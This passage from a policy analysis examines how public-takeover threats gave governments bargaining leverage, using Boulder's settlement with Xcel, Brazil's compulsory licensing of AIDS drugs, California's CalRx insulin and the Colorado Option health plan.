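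The shrinking budget helps explain why Boulder accepted Xcel's offer, but not why Xcel made it. If Xcel had been sure the city was about to give up, it could have waited until the tax ran out. It may have thought the remaining risk was worth removing. Suppose Xcel expected a takeover to deprive it of $350 million in future profits, and saw a 10 percent chance that this would happen without compensation. It would then have been willing to give up as much as $35 million to avoid the risk. But the $350 million figure was meant for use in litigation and was probably high.

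### What Xcel agreed to

The main parts of the settlement were an agreement to end the lawsuits, a new franchise, and an Energy Partnership Agreement on joint work. The twenty-year franchise runs from January 2021 to the end of 2040, and only the city can end it early.

| Subject | Xcel's undertaking | Consequence if Xcel falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Seek approval for a plan to cut its Colorado emissions 80 percent by 2030, and stay under limits for four separate years | The city may leave the franchise |
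| Burying power lines | Set aside 1 percent of its yearly electricity revenue in Boulder, plus the same share for the years without a franchise | The city can go to court |
| A later takeover | Accept a maximum price of $200 million, adjusted for inflation from 2024 | The city can go to court |
| Joint governance | Take part in three joint bodies | No specific penalty |
| Local projects | Consider an agreed list and develop those that both sides approve | No specific penalty |
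| 100 percent renewable power by 2030 | Work with the city towards its goal | No specific penalty |

The emissions limits apply to all the electricity Xcel sells in Colorado. If Xcel exceeds one, it owes the city nothing, but Boulder can end the franchise by a two-thirds vote of the council or by a ballot measure. To do so, it must act by December 15 of the year after the official emissions figure comes out. Boulder can also leave for any reason at the franchise's fifth, tenth and fifteenth anniversaries if it acts before the preceding December 15.

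If Boulder left its agreement with Xcel, the company would keep serving the city and collecting payment, much as it did between 2011 and 2020, until the city found another supplier. The right to leave therefore gives Boulder leverage only if a takeover is realistic.

Several other terms make a takeover easier. Boulder can reuse the commission's decisions and the approved asset list, and Xcel must pay to update the substation studies. Xcel also gave up its claim to legal fees from the dismissed case. In a later case, if the city bases its offer on an appraisal by a jointly chosen expert, Xcel can seek fees only if the court's valuation exceeds 150 percent of that offer. The $200 million maximum covers any award for lost future profits, which had been one of the largest risks, but not stranded costs, legal fees or most of the substation work.

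The partnership agreement is much looser. An executive team oversees it, a project team of city and company staff handles the daily work, and a panel of residents, businesses and university representatives gives advice. The first list of projects included a small independent grid at the historic Chautauqua park, home batteries, electric buses and a hydrogen pilot. The agreement describes these as projects that "could be implemented" within five years. Many would need money that nobody had committed, and some would need the commission's approval. The data-sharing terms are stricter. Xcel must correct errors within 15 business days, although it can ask for more time.

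### What the threat was worth

Weaver, the mayor and a longtime supporter of municipalization, told Utility Dive that Xcel had made it clear that "we would not have ended up with these commitments" without the threat. He valued the deal at about 70 percent of what a city utility could offer. Leslie Glustrom, a climate activist who had campaigned for the takeover, saw very little value in it, telling Boulder Weekly that "the only real commitment is that they will talk to us."

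On emissions, Glustrom's side has the better case. Xcel had announced in December 2018 that it would cut its carbon emissions by 80 percent by 2030, and the state then adopted the same target for it. The limits for individual years were also undemanding, at least on paper, because they came from 2019 forecasts, according to Xcel's presentation *Boulder Energy Partnership Agreement* (2024). Boulder had therefore obtained a right to leave if Xcel fell short of roughly what it already expected to achieve.

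Boulder's long campaign may have influenced the 2018 pledge. But Xcel made the pledge for its whole Colorado system, and the state had its own reasons to want lower emissions, so the settlement cannot account for much of those reductions.

Much of the line-burying money was standard too. Xcel spends 1 percent of its revenue in each franchise city on this work, and its previous contract with Boulder had the same provision. Boulder did get an extra payment for the ten years it had no franchise. Jackson described most of the franchise as "cookie-cutter", apart from the rights to leave. Boulder Beat's *Xcel, Boulder settlement* (2020) notes that some of those rights already existed, because state law let cities leave a twenty-year franchise in years ten and fifteen.

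That leaves the exit after five years, the exits tied to emissions, the maximum price, and access to Xcel's grid planning, which the company had previously kept secret. Weaver's account is convincing for these terms, because Xcel had little reason to offer them to a city that was not trying to replace it. Apart from the access to grid planning, though, the terms mostly made it easier for Boulder to threaten Xcel again, so their value depended on whether the city would be willing to do so.

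Suzanne Jones, a former mayor, predicted that Xcel's commitment to Boulder's goals would "evaporate" once the threat of replacement was gone. Ron Lehr, a former chair of the state commission, thought the exit rights would continue to give the city leverage if its leaders kept checking Xcel's performance.

### What happened after the vote

Xcel missed the first two emissions limits. The table shows amounts in millions of short tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. The company gave the council the forecasts for 2027 and 2030 in August 2026.

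| Year | Limit | Result or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| 2024 | 13.6 | Missed |
| 2027 | 11.5 | 8.1 (forecast) |
| 2030 | 6.9 | 3.8 (forecast) |

The company blamed the 2022 result on low renewable output and a cold winter that increased demand. In February 2024, it expected to exceed that year's limit by more than five times as much as in 2022, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2024). That would be over 1.5 million tons, or about 11 percent of the limit.

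City staff expect Xcel to meet the 2027 limit comfortably, but the margin has shrunk. The company's forecast for that year rose from 6.6 million tons in early 2024 to 8.1 million by August 2026. Best (2026) reported in *How long should Xcel keep this coal plant running?* that state regulators have also been considering a proposal to keep Comanche 2, one of Xcel's coal units, running through 2027. Boulder Reporting Lab found that city staff are less sure about 2030, because failed projects, construction delays and customer growth have left Xcel short of the resources it needs.

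Boulder has not used its exit rights. It can no longer leave over the 2022 limit, and its first chance to leave without a reason expired on December 15, 2025. If the official 2024 figure came out in 2025, the city has until December 15, 2026, to leave over it. Xcel's promise not to fund campaigns covers only votes on the first two exits.

In April 2025, some residents began collecting signatures for a ballot measure to end the franchise, but they had dropped the petition by late May, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *Boulder residents drop bid to exit Xcel Energy deal* (2025). That December, around the time the five-year deadline passed, windstorms led Xcel to shut off power to thousands of customers to prevent wildfires, and some went without it for days.

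In January 2026 the council approved a letter to Xcel complaining about the shutoffs, rising bills and both missed limits. "Two missed milestones out of two is not a positive start," the council wrote. The draft also stated that the city was not seeking to leave the franchise at that time, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *Simply not acceptable Boulder City Council warns Xcel over prolonged power shutoffs* (2026). Xcel replied that it valued the feedback and looked forward to working together further.

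The city's restraint is understandable. Boulder could have punished Xcel for exceeding the 2022 limit by less than 2 percent only by ending the contract, and that would have hurt Xcel only if the city also restarted a takeover costing hundreds of millions of dollars. A smaller penalty might have been more credible. At $10 for each excess ton, for example, Xcel would have owed $3 million for 2022, and the city could have collected it without another election.

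The local projects have also disappointed the city. Denver7's *Boulder's City Council drafts letter expressing 'major concerns'* reported that the council's letter relayed the advisory panel's frustration at "the absence of projects demonstrating material emissions reductions". The partnership's plan calls for 2,316 households a year to join programmes for replacing gas appliances with electric ones. In 2024 Xcel gave rebates for only 564 heat pumps and 62 heat-pump water heaters, according to the City of Boulder's *Boulder Xcel Energy Partnership Agreement Progress*. Some households may have installed them without applying for a rebate.

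Xcel has kept its promise on burying lines, as the council acknowledged. But the yearly allocation is about $1.2 million, and burying roughly one mile of line along Broadway cost $3.9 million. At that price, the $33 million expected over the whole franchise would pay for eight to nine miles.

The settlement did not limit Xcel's prices, which the state commission still regulates. In November 2022 Xcel asked to collect another $262.3 million a year from its customers, which would have raised household bills by 8.2 percent. Other parties negotiated this down to increases of 1.7 to 4.4 percent, but the City of Boulder refused to join their agreement and questioned the return that Xcel wanted for its shareholders. Boulder would have had the right to take part in the rate case even without the franchise.

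### Minneapolis and Winter Park

Minneapolis, which also buys its electricity from Xcel, got a partnership with the company without a decade of litigation. Its franchises with Xcel and the gas company CenterPoint were due to expire at the end of 2014. In 2013 local campaigners pressed for a November ballot measure that would have let the city form its own utility. The council dropped the measure that August after the companies offered to cooperate on the city's climate goals. In 2014 the city and the two companies set up the Clean Energy Partnership, with a board of city officials and company executives. The new franchises had shorter terms than the old ones.

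So a city that had spent very little could get the looser half of Boulder's settlement, with its joint bodies and work plans. Boulder's extra years of effort added the maximum price and the exits tied to emissions. The two cases are not independent, however. Xcel was already fighting Boulder in 2013, which may have made a vote in Minneapolis look more dangerous.

Winter Park, a small city in Florida, did complete a takeover. Its franchise contract with the company that became Progress Energy gave the city the right to buy the local network when the contract ended, at a price set by arbitrators. The contract expired in 2001. In 2003 the arbitrators set a price of about $42 million, and voters approved the purchase by a large majority. The city began running the system in June 2005 and has since been burying its power lines.

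Winter Park's voters knew what they would pay for the network before they made the final decision, and the company could not keep the question open for ten years. If Boulder tries again, its maximum price gives it part of that advantage. But federal regulators would still have to decide how much the city owed for stranded costs, which Xcel has estimated at more than the price of the network.

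## Public production of medicines in Brazil and California

Public laboratories in Brazil already made AIDS drugs, so the health ministry had a better idea of what it would cost to replace Merck or Roche than Boulder had during the ten years it spent trying to work out the cost of replacing Xcel. From 2001 the ministry combined that knowledge with a legal power to override patents, and the companies that sold it the newer drugs made some very large price cuts.

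The ministry started from a weak bargaining position. Since 1996 Brazil has guaranteed free treatment to everyone with HIV who needs it. Once a drug enters the treatment guidelines, the ministry has to supply it even if the price is high. Being the country's only buyer of these drugs should help the ministry bargain, but a company with a patent has little reason to offer a lower price to a large customer that has no other supplier. *Strategies for price reduction of HIV medicines under a monopoly situation* (Chaves, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2016) found no sign that the price of one patented drug, atazanavir, fell when the ministry bought more of it.

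### Compulsory licences and a public laboratory

A compulsory licence is a government's permission to make or import a patented product without the patent owner's consent. The World Trade Organization (WTO) allows such licences under its agreement on intellectual property. A government must normally negotiate with the owner first, but it can skip this step in a national emergency or when the product is for public, non-commercial use. In November 2001 the WTO's members declared at Doha that each country may decide the grounds on which it grants a licence.

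Permission is of little use if nobody can supply the drug. Brazil did not recognize patents on medicines until 1997, so its public laboratories could legally copy the older AIDS drugs. One of them, Farmanguinhos, belongs to the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation, a public health research institute. The laboratories imported most of the active ingredients from China and India and did only the last stage of production, turning them into pills and capsules. *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil* (Nunn, Fonseca and colleagues, 2007) cites an estimate that ingredients make up 75 percent of the cost of producing AIDS drugs. A laboratory that regularly buys them can therefore work out most of what a competitor's pill costs to make, as long as somebody sells the ingredient.

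The economists Ramani and Urias, who modelled Brazil's drug price negotiations, list fourteen between 2001 and 2014. The table shows four of these, with prices in dollars per pill. They give only the starting and final prices for the negotiations with Merck in 2001 and with Abbott.

| Negotiation | Price before | Brazil asked for | Company offered | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck, efavirenz 200 mg, 2001 | $2.05 | – | – | $0.84 |
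| Roche, nelfinavir, 2001 | $1.07 | $0.64 | $0.93 | $0.64 |
| Abbott, lopinavir/ritonavir, 2005 | $1.17 | – | – | $0.63 |
| Merck, efavirenz 600 mg, 2007 | $1.59 | $0.65 | $1.11 | About $0.45, from generic makers |

### Merck and Roche in 2001

In March 2001 Merck cut the prices of two AIDS drugs by 65 and 59 percent. Brazil's health ministry had threatened to override the patents and have a state laboratory make the drugs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil Gets Roche to Cut Price of Drug*. Brazil was already making eight of the twelve drugs in its treatment programme, so Merck had reason to take the threat seriously.

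Roche held out longer. The ministry wanted 40 percent off nelfinavir and Roche offered 13 percent, The Independent reported in *Brazil moves to break patent on Aids drug*. The health minister, José Serra, then announced that Brazil would license the drug and have its own version ready by February 2002. Serra said local production would be 40 percent cheaper, "so Roche would have to offer at least that", according to CBS News. Roche cut its price by 40 percent and Brazil did not issue the licence. The cut equalled the saving Serra expected from local production, as the outside-option principle predicts.

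Under Serra's timetable, the ministry would have needed stocks or imports for about two months after Roche's contract ended in December 2001, even if the laboratory had finished on time. Roche may have doubted that the laboratory would, but if Roche was wrong, it would have lost its only Brazilian customer for the drug.

The United States had meanwhile brought a complaint at the WTO against Brazil's patent law, which allowed the government to license a patent if its owner did not manufacture in Brazil. A ruling against Brazil could have led to trade sanctions. Merck, an American company, nevertheless made its cuts in March, while the complaint was pending. The United States withdrew it on June 25, and The Pharma Letter, in *Brazil plans Viracept compulsory license* (2001), expected this to put more pressure on Roche, whose 13 percent offer Brazil had rejected in May. The withdrawal probably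 made Brazil's threat more believable, because carrying it out now carried less risk of sanctions.

Bad publicity may also have influenced both companies. Drug makers had recently dropped a lawsuit over South Africa's medicines law after critics accused them of putting profits before lives. But concern about publicity would not explain why Roche's price cut matched the saving Serra expected from local production.

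### Abbott in 2005

In 2005 the ministry threatened to license lopinavir/ritonavir, a combination drug made by the American company Abbott. The price fell by 46 percent, to $0.63 a pill. Abbott also signed a seven-year contract to supply a newer, heat-stable version for $920 per patient per year. Under the contract, the price would hold even if Brazil later became unable to make the drug or unwilling to license it.

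The ministry may have stockpiled AIDS drugs to prepare for the talks. Nunn and colleagues estimate that it bought over 50 percent more doses in 2005 than in 2004, while the number of patients rose by only 8 percent. The programme's officials did not explain the increase, but Nunn and colleagues consider it plausible that the ministry wanted a reserve during price negotiations. A reserve would have let it hold out longer for a better offer.

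By 2006 Brazil was paying 72 percent less for the drug than other middle-income countries. Nunn and colleagues think that emerging competition from generic makers also probably led Abbott to sign. In 2007 Abbott cut its price for 40 more low- and middle-income countries. Most of those countries had no laboratory like Farmanguinhos, so competition might have brought Brazil its discount anyway, only later.

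### The efavirenz licence of 2007

Merck and the ministry began new talks over efavirenz in November 2006. Brazil was paying $1.59 for each 600 mg tablet and asked to pay $0.65, the price Merck charged Thailand. Merck offered a 2 percent discount, according to KFF Health News' *Brazilian Health Minister Says Country Will Purchase Generic Version of Merck Antiretroviral*.

In late April 2007 the ministry declared the drug to be of public interest, a legal step required before a licence. Brazil's patent office, the National Institute of Industrial Property, notes that such a declaration usually intensifies price talks by itself. Merck raised its discount to 30 percent, for a price of $1.11. *Brazil takes steps to import cheaper AIDS drug under trade law* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2007) reports that the ministry called this unsatisfactory because it could buy the drug elsewhere for $0.45.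 On May 4 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed the licence.

About 75,000 Brazilians were taking efavirenz, one tablet a day. At that volume, Merck's offer would have cost Brazil about $18 million a year more than the generic price. Accepting it therefore made sense only if Brazil expected retaliation from Merck or the US government to cost more than that.

This fits the explanation in Ramani and Urias (2015), *Access to critical medicines*. In their model, a company that knows everything about the government's position always offers just enough to prevent a licence, so a government issues one only when the company has misjudged it. They think Merck probably overestimated Brazil's fear of reprisals.

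Merck may also have had a reason to let Brazil issue a compulsory licence rather than match the Thai price. It charged most middle-income countries $1.80 a day for efavirenz, according to a Reuters report summarized by KFF Health News. If it had given Brazil the Thai price, other countries could have asked for the same. A company in that position might prefer to lose one customer than to lower its price for many.

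Intellectual Property Watch's *Compulsory licences positive for the south with conditions study finds* (2012) notes that Brazil's Farmanguinhos could not manufacture efavirenz immediately. The ministry imported generic tablets from India instead. In September 2008, sixteen months after the licence, the health minister announced that Brazilian production would begin, and by 2009 a public laboratory was supplying the drug. Without the Indian companies, the ministry would have had to keep buying from Merck for most of that time or leave patients without treatment. Imports also tend to be at least as cheap as local production. In a review of compulsory licences presented at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (2021), prices fell by an average of 67 to 79 percent for imported drugs and 65 to 67 percent for locally made ones.

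### What Brazil gained from its threats

Nunn and colleagues estimate that Brazil saved about $1.2 billion between 2001 and 2005 because patented AIDS drugs became cheaper. They compared actual spending with what Brazil would have spent if those prices had not fallen, so the estimate includes any price cuts that growing competition would have produced without a threat from Brazil. In May 2006, for example, the Indian company Cipla offered generic tenofovir for $700 per patient per year. At about the same time, the American company Gilead halved its price for the drug in Brazil.

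Some of Brazil's locally made generics cost two to four times as much as in other developing countries, and Nunn and colleagues put the extra cost at $110 million over the same five years. Even if the threats accounted for only a fifth of the $1.2 billion, they would have saved more than twice this extra cost. Nunn and colleagues warn that Brazil might lose its ability to negotiate steep price cuts if the ministry stopped making generics.

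Meiners, Sagaon-Teyssier and colleagues (2011) provide some evidence in *Modeling HIV/AIDS Drug Price Determinants in Brazil* that the threats mattered. They compared the prices Brazil paid the same supplier in consecutive years for 21 AIDS drugs, from 1996 to 2009. The original makers' prices fell in 85 percent of these comparisons and generic makers' prices in 55 percent. The researchers conclude that original makers tend to set prices strategically to offset both licensing threats and generic competition. The two pressures often occurred together, so it is hard to say how much either would have lowered prices alone.

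A public laboratory could achieve little when Brazil had no other source of a drug, as the case of atazanavir shows. The drug's maker, Bristol-Myers Squibb, had licensed generic companies to sell it only in Africa and India, so Brazil could not import their versions. Chaves and colleagues found that Brazil paid more than both the company's lowest price elsewhere and the generic price.

In 2011 Farmanguinhos signed an agreement with Bristol-Myers Squibb to learn how to make atazanavir. The price was to fall by 5 percent a year. In return, Farmanguinhos had to buy the ministry's entire supply from the company for the first three years after regulatory approval, and half of it for another two. Between 2011 and 2013 the price of a 200 mg capsule fell only from 3.47 to 3.40 reais, though inflation reduced its real value further. In the two years before the agreement, the inflation-adjusted price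 had fallen by 37.6 percent. Chaves and colleagues argue that by binding itself to Bristol-Myers Squibb, the government gave up other ways of challenging the company's monopoly.

### California's own insulin

California has also tried to compete with drug companies, but without a laboratory of its own. Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi control more than 90 percent of the world's insulin market, and their high American list prices had caused national outrage. Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a state drug programme in January 2019. The California Affordable Drug Manufacturing Act of 2020 allowed the state to develop, produce and distribute generic drugs, which it sells under the name CalRx.

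In March 2023 California Governor Gavin Newsom announced a $50 million contract with Civica, a nonprofit drug maker based in Utah, to develop three kinds of insulin. His office's *CalRx FACT SHEET* (2023) listed planned maximum prices of $30 for a vial and $55 for a box of five pens, compared with usual prices of $300 and more than $500. The state had also set aside $50 million for a factory in California.

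Civica's own insulin was still not ready in late 2025, and the state had cancelled funding for the factory to save money, so Newsom announced a substitute that October. Biocon Biologics, an Indian company, already made a long-acting insulin that American regulators had approved as interchangeable with Sanofi's Lantus. Civica would distribute it in California with a CalRx label. CalRx set the price to pharmacies at $45 for five pens and suggested a maximum of $55 for patients (CalRx, 2025).

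Sales began on January 1, 2026, nearly three years after the Civica announcement. The pens sold at the price the state had promised, but the planned $30 vials and two rapid-acting insulins were not yet available. Civica also sells the Biocon product in the rest of the United States, so patients elsewhere can buy it without a state programme.

By August 2026 California had distributed more than 120,000 boxes of insulin, according to KFF Health News' *Newsom Promotes Affordable Insulin* (2026). That would supply about 17,000 people if each used one box a month. Nearly 3.7 million adults in the state have a diabetes diagnosis, though many do not need insulin. The state did not know how many boxes pharmacies had dispensed. One Sacramento pharmacist had never heard of the product, even though Lantus was on back order for about two weeks. Geoffrey Joyce, a health policy researcher at the University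 of Southern California, called the state's generic drug effort largely symbolic for now.

### Why insulin prices fell in 2023

CalRx's *Low-cost, biosimilar insulin for all Californians who need it* argues that cheap public insulin pressures other manufacturers to lower their prices. The three large companies announced list price cuts in the first half of March 2023, almost three years before CalRx insulin went on sale. Lilly cut its most commonly prescribed insulins by 70 percent, Novo Nordisk announced cuts of up to 75 percent, and Sanofi cut Lantus by 78 percent. Newsom presented the Civica contract a few days later, on March 18. The companies had known about California's plans since at least 2020, so the threat may have contributed, but a change in federal law gave them a much stronger reason to cut prices.

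Drug companies pay a rebate to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, for each unit that its patients use. For most brand-name drugs, the rebate is at least 23.1 percent of the price, plus any amount by which the price has risen faster than inflation since the drug's launch. The total rebate was capped at the drug's price until January 1, 2024, when a law that Congress passed in 2021 removed the cap.

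Suppose an insulin's launch price, adjusted for inflation, is $50, and the company now charges $300. The Medicaid rebate is $69 plus $250, or $319. Under the old limit, the company would have paid $300 and earned nothing from Medicaid. Under the new rule, it would lose $19 on every unit. If it cut the price to $90, the rebate would fall to about $61 and it would keep $29. The company would lose revenue from some other buyers, but less than the size of the cut suggests, because it was already giving many insurers large discounts.

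The timing supports this explanation. Novo Nordisk's and Sanofi's cuts took effect on the day the limit ended, and Lilly's main cuts came in the months before. The rule also discourages companies from reversing the cuts, because a company that raised its prices faster than inflation would again owe Medicaid more. California had no comparable way to penalize price increases.

The federal $35 cap is a weaker explanation. Since January 2023 it has limited what Medicare patients pay for a month's supply of insulin, but it does not limit the list price, because the insurer covers the rest. It did give politicians and patients a figure to demand from everyone else, and the companies extended similar limits to other patients. By November 2026, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had also set caps for private insurance, according to KFF's *Exploring Insulin Cost-Sharing Caps for Patients with Private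 Coverage* (2026).

CalRx was probably a minor cause of the 2023 cuts, and the cuts reduced the savings its own product could offer. In August 2026 the state compared its $55 box with popular brands at $89 to $411 before pharmacy markups. Three years earlier, when the $55 price was still a plan, the state had compared it with more than $500. The two comparisons use different kinds of prices, but a patient who switches from the cheapest of those brands now saves far less than the 90 percent Newsom promised.

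### Knowing the cost and shortening the delay

A public laboratory lets a government estimate what a drug costs to make and judge how large a discount to demand. Serra could reject a 13 percent discount on nelfinavir because the ministry had its own cost estimate. Without one, a minister might have found the offer reasonable. The estimate also meant that Roche could not easily claim a 40 percent cut was impossible. Chaves and colleagues list evidence on production costs among the factors that strengthen the ministry's position when a drug has only one seller.

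California knows much less about what its insulin costs to make. It knows that pharmacies pay $45 for five Biocon pens, but that price includes a profit margin. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières pays $2.14 each for pens of the same type of insulin, or $10.70 for five, according to *Estimated Sustainable Cost-Based Prices for Diabetes Medicines*. Meeting American rules and distributing the product may explain much of the difference. California could better judge how much if it made its own insulin.

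If a public laboratory is inefficient, its cost estimate will be too high and the government will ask for too small a discount. Brazil's laboratories spent more than foreign producers to make several older drugs, so Roche may have been able to give a discount of more than 40 percent. In the 2007 talks the ministry relied on the prices of generic makers abroad, which were a better guide to how low the price of efavirenz could go.

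A laboratory also shortens the time between issuing a licence and supplying the drug to patients, but only if it has done the preparatory work and can meet quality standards. In Thailand, the Global Fund, which finances treatment in poorer countries, granted $133 million in 2003 to upgrade the government's drug plant. It withdrew its support in 2006 because the plant still did not meet World Health Organization standards.

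A manufacturer can do much of the preparation before any dispute. The Bolar exception lets it develop its own version of a drug and seek approval for it while the patent is still in force. Chaves and colleagues recommend that Brazil use this exception early, because it would speed up local production and improve the ministry's cost estimates. Farmanguinhos could have begun this work on efavirenz years before 2007. The ministry would then have depended less on Indian suppliers, and Merck would have had less reason to think that a 30 percent discount was enough.

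## The public option in American health insurance

California's insulin, sold alongside private brands, is an example of what Americans call a public option. *The Public Options Tool Kit* (Kahn, 2026) uses the definition by law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott: a government programme that provides an important service at a reasonable cost and "coexists, quite peaceably, with one or more private options". In health insurance, the term usually means a government plan that people can buy instead of a private one.

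A public option can help both the people who buy it and those who keep private insurance. Suppose private plans cost $500 a month and the government sells a similar one for $440. A customer who switches saves $60 a month. If private insurers then cut their price to $460 to keep their remaining customers, everyone who stays saves $40 a month.

A government plan can spend less on marketing and doesn't need to make a profit, but most of a premium pays for medical care. The plan can therefore charge much less than private insurers only if hospitals and doctors accept lower payments. This gives hospitals as much reason as insurers to oppose a public option.

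Most public option proposals would offer the government plan unconditionally. A few would offer it only if private insurers first failed to meet a condition set in the law, so they work as statutes with a trigger.

### Two federal fallback plans

In December 2003 Congress gave older Americans drug coverage through Medicare and left private insurers to provide it from 2006. Few companies then sold insurance for drugs alone, and nobody knew how many would try. The law therefore included a fallback. In any area where fewer than two private insurers offered plans, the government would hire a contractor to run one and would bear the financial risk itself. Insurers submitted their first bids in 2005. Dozens of plans entered most regions, and the government has never had to use the fallback.

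The subsidies explain insurers' participation better than the threat of a government fallback does. The government paid about three-quarters of the cost of basic coverage and shared insurers' losses in the early years. The fallback gave insurers little to fear, because a company that stayed out of a region had no drug customers there to lose to a government plan. It protected patients in case the subsidies were not generous enough to attract insurers.

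During the 2009 debate over health reform, Senator Olympia Snowe, a Republican from Maine, proposed a public option with a trigger based on price. A nonprofit government corporation would have sold insurance in any state where fewer than 95 percent of residents could get affordable private coverage. Insurers would have had a chance to meet that standard first. The proposal threatened them because they already had customers in every state.

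Many supporters of a public option disliked the idea because they expected Congress to define "affordable" so loosely that the government plan would never appear. They pointed to the unused Medicare fallback. Senate leaders chose a public option that states could opt out of, then dropped it in December 2009 because they could not find sixty votes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created marketplaces, or exchanges, where people without employer coverage can buy private insurance with federal help, but it did not create a government plan to compete there.

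### Colorado's original threat

Colorado Democrats introduced a bill with a more detailed trigger in March 2021. It applied to insurance that people buy for themselves or small businesses buy for their staff, which covers about 15 percent of the state's residents. Dylan Roberts, the lead sponsor in the House, estimated that about half of those residents would join a state plan if one opened, according to CPR News' *Either By Public Option Or Health Provider Cooperation* (2021).

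Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 21-1232* (2021), as introduced, the state would design a standard plan and encourage private insurers to sell it. The insurers would aim for premiums 10 percent below their own 2021 level in 2023 and 20 percent below it in 2024. If an independent analysis showed that "all carriers" had missed these goals, a new public body, the Colorado Option Authority, would sell the standard plan. The authority would have opened in 2025, according to KFF Health News' *What a Difference a Year Makes*.

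The state insurance commissioner would set the authority's payments to hospitals and doctors, who would have to accept its patients or face discipline against their licences. This made the threat much more believable, because a new insurer normally has to persuade hospitals to join its network, and they have little reason to accept low payments from an insurer competing with those that pay them more.

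Other parts of the bill weakened the threat. The authority could operate only with a federal waiver and federal money, so Colorado could not carry out the threat alone. Read literally, the words "all carriers" also meant that a single small insurer could keep the state out of the market by meeting the goals, so every other insurer could leave the cutting to that one.

### What the sponsors traded away

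Opponents spent more than $1 million on television advertising against the bill, according to The Colorado Sun (2021). In late April, after weeks of talks, the bill's sponsors announced they would drop the state-run plan. Private insurers would instead have to sell the standard plan, and the state could intervene in what they paid hospitals if premiums stayed too high. In return, the state's hospital and insurance associations agreed to stop opposing the bill. Governor Jared Polis signed it on June 16.

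| | Bill as introduced in March | Deal announced in April | Act signed in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final premium target | 20% below 2021, by 2024 | 18% lower, by 2025 | 15% below 2021 by 2025, after adjusting for medical inflation |
| Private insurers' role | Could sell the standard plan | Had to sell it | Had to sell it |
| If insurers missed the target | State would sell its own plan | Hearing, then possible limits on provider rates | Hearing, then possible limits on provider rates |
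| Lowest hospital rate the state could set | Left to the commissioner | 165% of what Medicare pays | 165% of what Medicare pays |

The adjustment for inflation was a bigger concession than it looks. Suppose an insurer charged $400 a month in 2021 and medical inflation ran at 3 percent a year. The original bill set a goal of $320 for 2024. The act first adjusts the 2021 premium for inflation, to about $450 by 2025, and then takes off 15 percent. That leaves $383, only 4 percent less than the insurer charged in 2021. Customers still gain if premiums would otherwise have risen, but a family comparing its bills would hardly notice the cut.

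Roberts told The Colorado Sun that "the introduced version of the bill was a starting point", which suggests that the sponsors had always been willing to trade away the state plan. Joe Hanel of the Colorado Health Institute, a nonpartisan research group, told KFF Health News that the sponsors probably wanted a law the industry would not spend years attacking. The pandemic gave them another reason to compromise because it had made hospitals harder to criticize, even though the state's hospitals had averaged a profit margin of 15.6 percent in 2018, among the highest in the country.

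Democrats controlled both chambers and could in principle have passed the original bill. But the Senate approved even the weaker version by only 19 votes to 16, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Standardized Health Benefit Plan Colorado Option* (2021). Two Democrats changing sides would have defeated it. KSUT's *Healthcare Reform Bill Advances In Colorado Legislature* (2021) reported that some who voted for it doubted it would work. The industry therefore faced a serious risk of a state plan.

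The industry's concession was still unusual. Sabrina Corlette of Georgetown University told CPR News in *‘Public Option’ Compromise Would Require Health Insurers To Offer Price-Controlled Plans* (2021) that insurers and hospitals nationally refuse to accept any government rate-setting. In Colorado they agreed not to fight it. The threat of a state plan is the most likely reason, but Iman Jodeh, another sponsor, said that industry groups compromised partly because the standard plan would bring them new customers. Hospitals had asked for a minimum rate of 200 percent of Medicare and settled for 165 percent.

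### The commissioner's power over hospitals

Each March, insurers must tell the commissioner whether their standard plans, called Colorado Option plans, will meet the next year's target. An insurer that expects to miss it must explain why and can name the hospitals whose prices are the cause. The commissioner can then call the insurer and those hospitals to a public hearing and set the rates that the hospitals must accept from Colorado Option plans.

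The Colorado General Assembly's act limits how far hospital rates can fall. The commissioner cannot set a rate below 165 percent of Medicare's for any hospital, and the minimum is at least 195 percent for a small rural hospital outside a larger chain. The commissioner also cannot cut a hospital's rate by more than 20 percent in a year. If an insurer pays a hospital 250 percent of Medicare's rate, the commissioner could lower that to 200 percent in the first year and 165 percent in the second.

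A hospital that refuses to take part faces fines of up to $10,000 a day for the first thirty days and $40,000 a day after that, for a total of up to $2.7 million over ninety days. The state could also suspend its licence. Few of Xcel's promises to Boulder carried such a clear penalty.

The state's power over hospitals also strengthens private insurers in their own negotiations, even when the state does not exercise it. One insurer told the state's evaluators that it had warned hospitals to accept lower rates or risk a hearing, and most accepted.

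### Results from 2023 to 2026

Colorado Option plans went on sale for 2023. The enrolment shares below come from *Analysis of the Colorado Option* (Pohl, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by the research firm Mathematica for the state's Division of Insurance.

| Plan year | Premium requirement | Colorado Option share of sign-ups on the state exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5% below 2021, adjusted for medical inflation | 13% |
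| 2024 | 10% below | 34% |
| 2025 | 15% below | 47% |
| 2026 | Rise no faster than medical inflation | – |

In 2023 only Denver Health, a small insurer, met the target on every Colorado Option plan it sold, and it was also the only insurer to say it could meet the 2024 target, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Health insurers balk at price demands*. If the original trigger had applied to these easier targets, Denver Health alone might have stopped the state from launching a plan.

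The commissioner scheduled hearings for the 2024 plans but cancelled them when insurers and hospitals settled. In the first case, which involved the insurer Cigna, the hospitals said their prices were already below the legal minimum or as low as they could afford. InsuranceNewsNet's *Why a showdown over Jared Polis' big health insurance reform program fizzled* reports that Cigna expected the settlement to reduce its premiums by "at least 0.3%", which is at least $1.50 a month on a $500 premium.

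The commissioner has still not held a hearing. For 2026, the Colorado Division of Insurance reported that the important hospitals had generally accepted rates in line with those the commissioner could have set. But UnitedHealthcare notified the Division that its plans for small businesses would miss the required targets in much of the state. Lower hospital rates are evidently not enough to meet them. Ingold (2023), a health reporter, had noted that drug costs or unexpectedly high inflation could make an insurer miss the targets even if it paid hospitals the legal minimum.

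Insurers also objected to the use of 2021 premiums as the baseline for the targets. They had based those premiums on claims from 2019, according to *Colorado Option Public Hearings*, an analysis of the 2024 filings, so the targets did not reflect how much care people used after the pandemic. This complaint is fair, so the share of insurers that missed the targets is a poor measure of the programme's effect.

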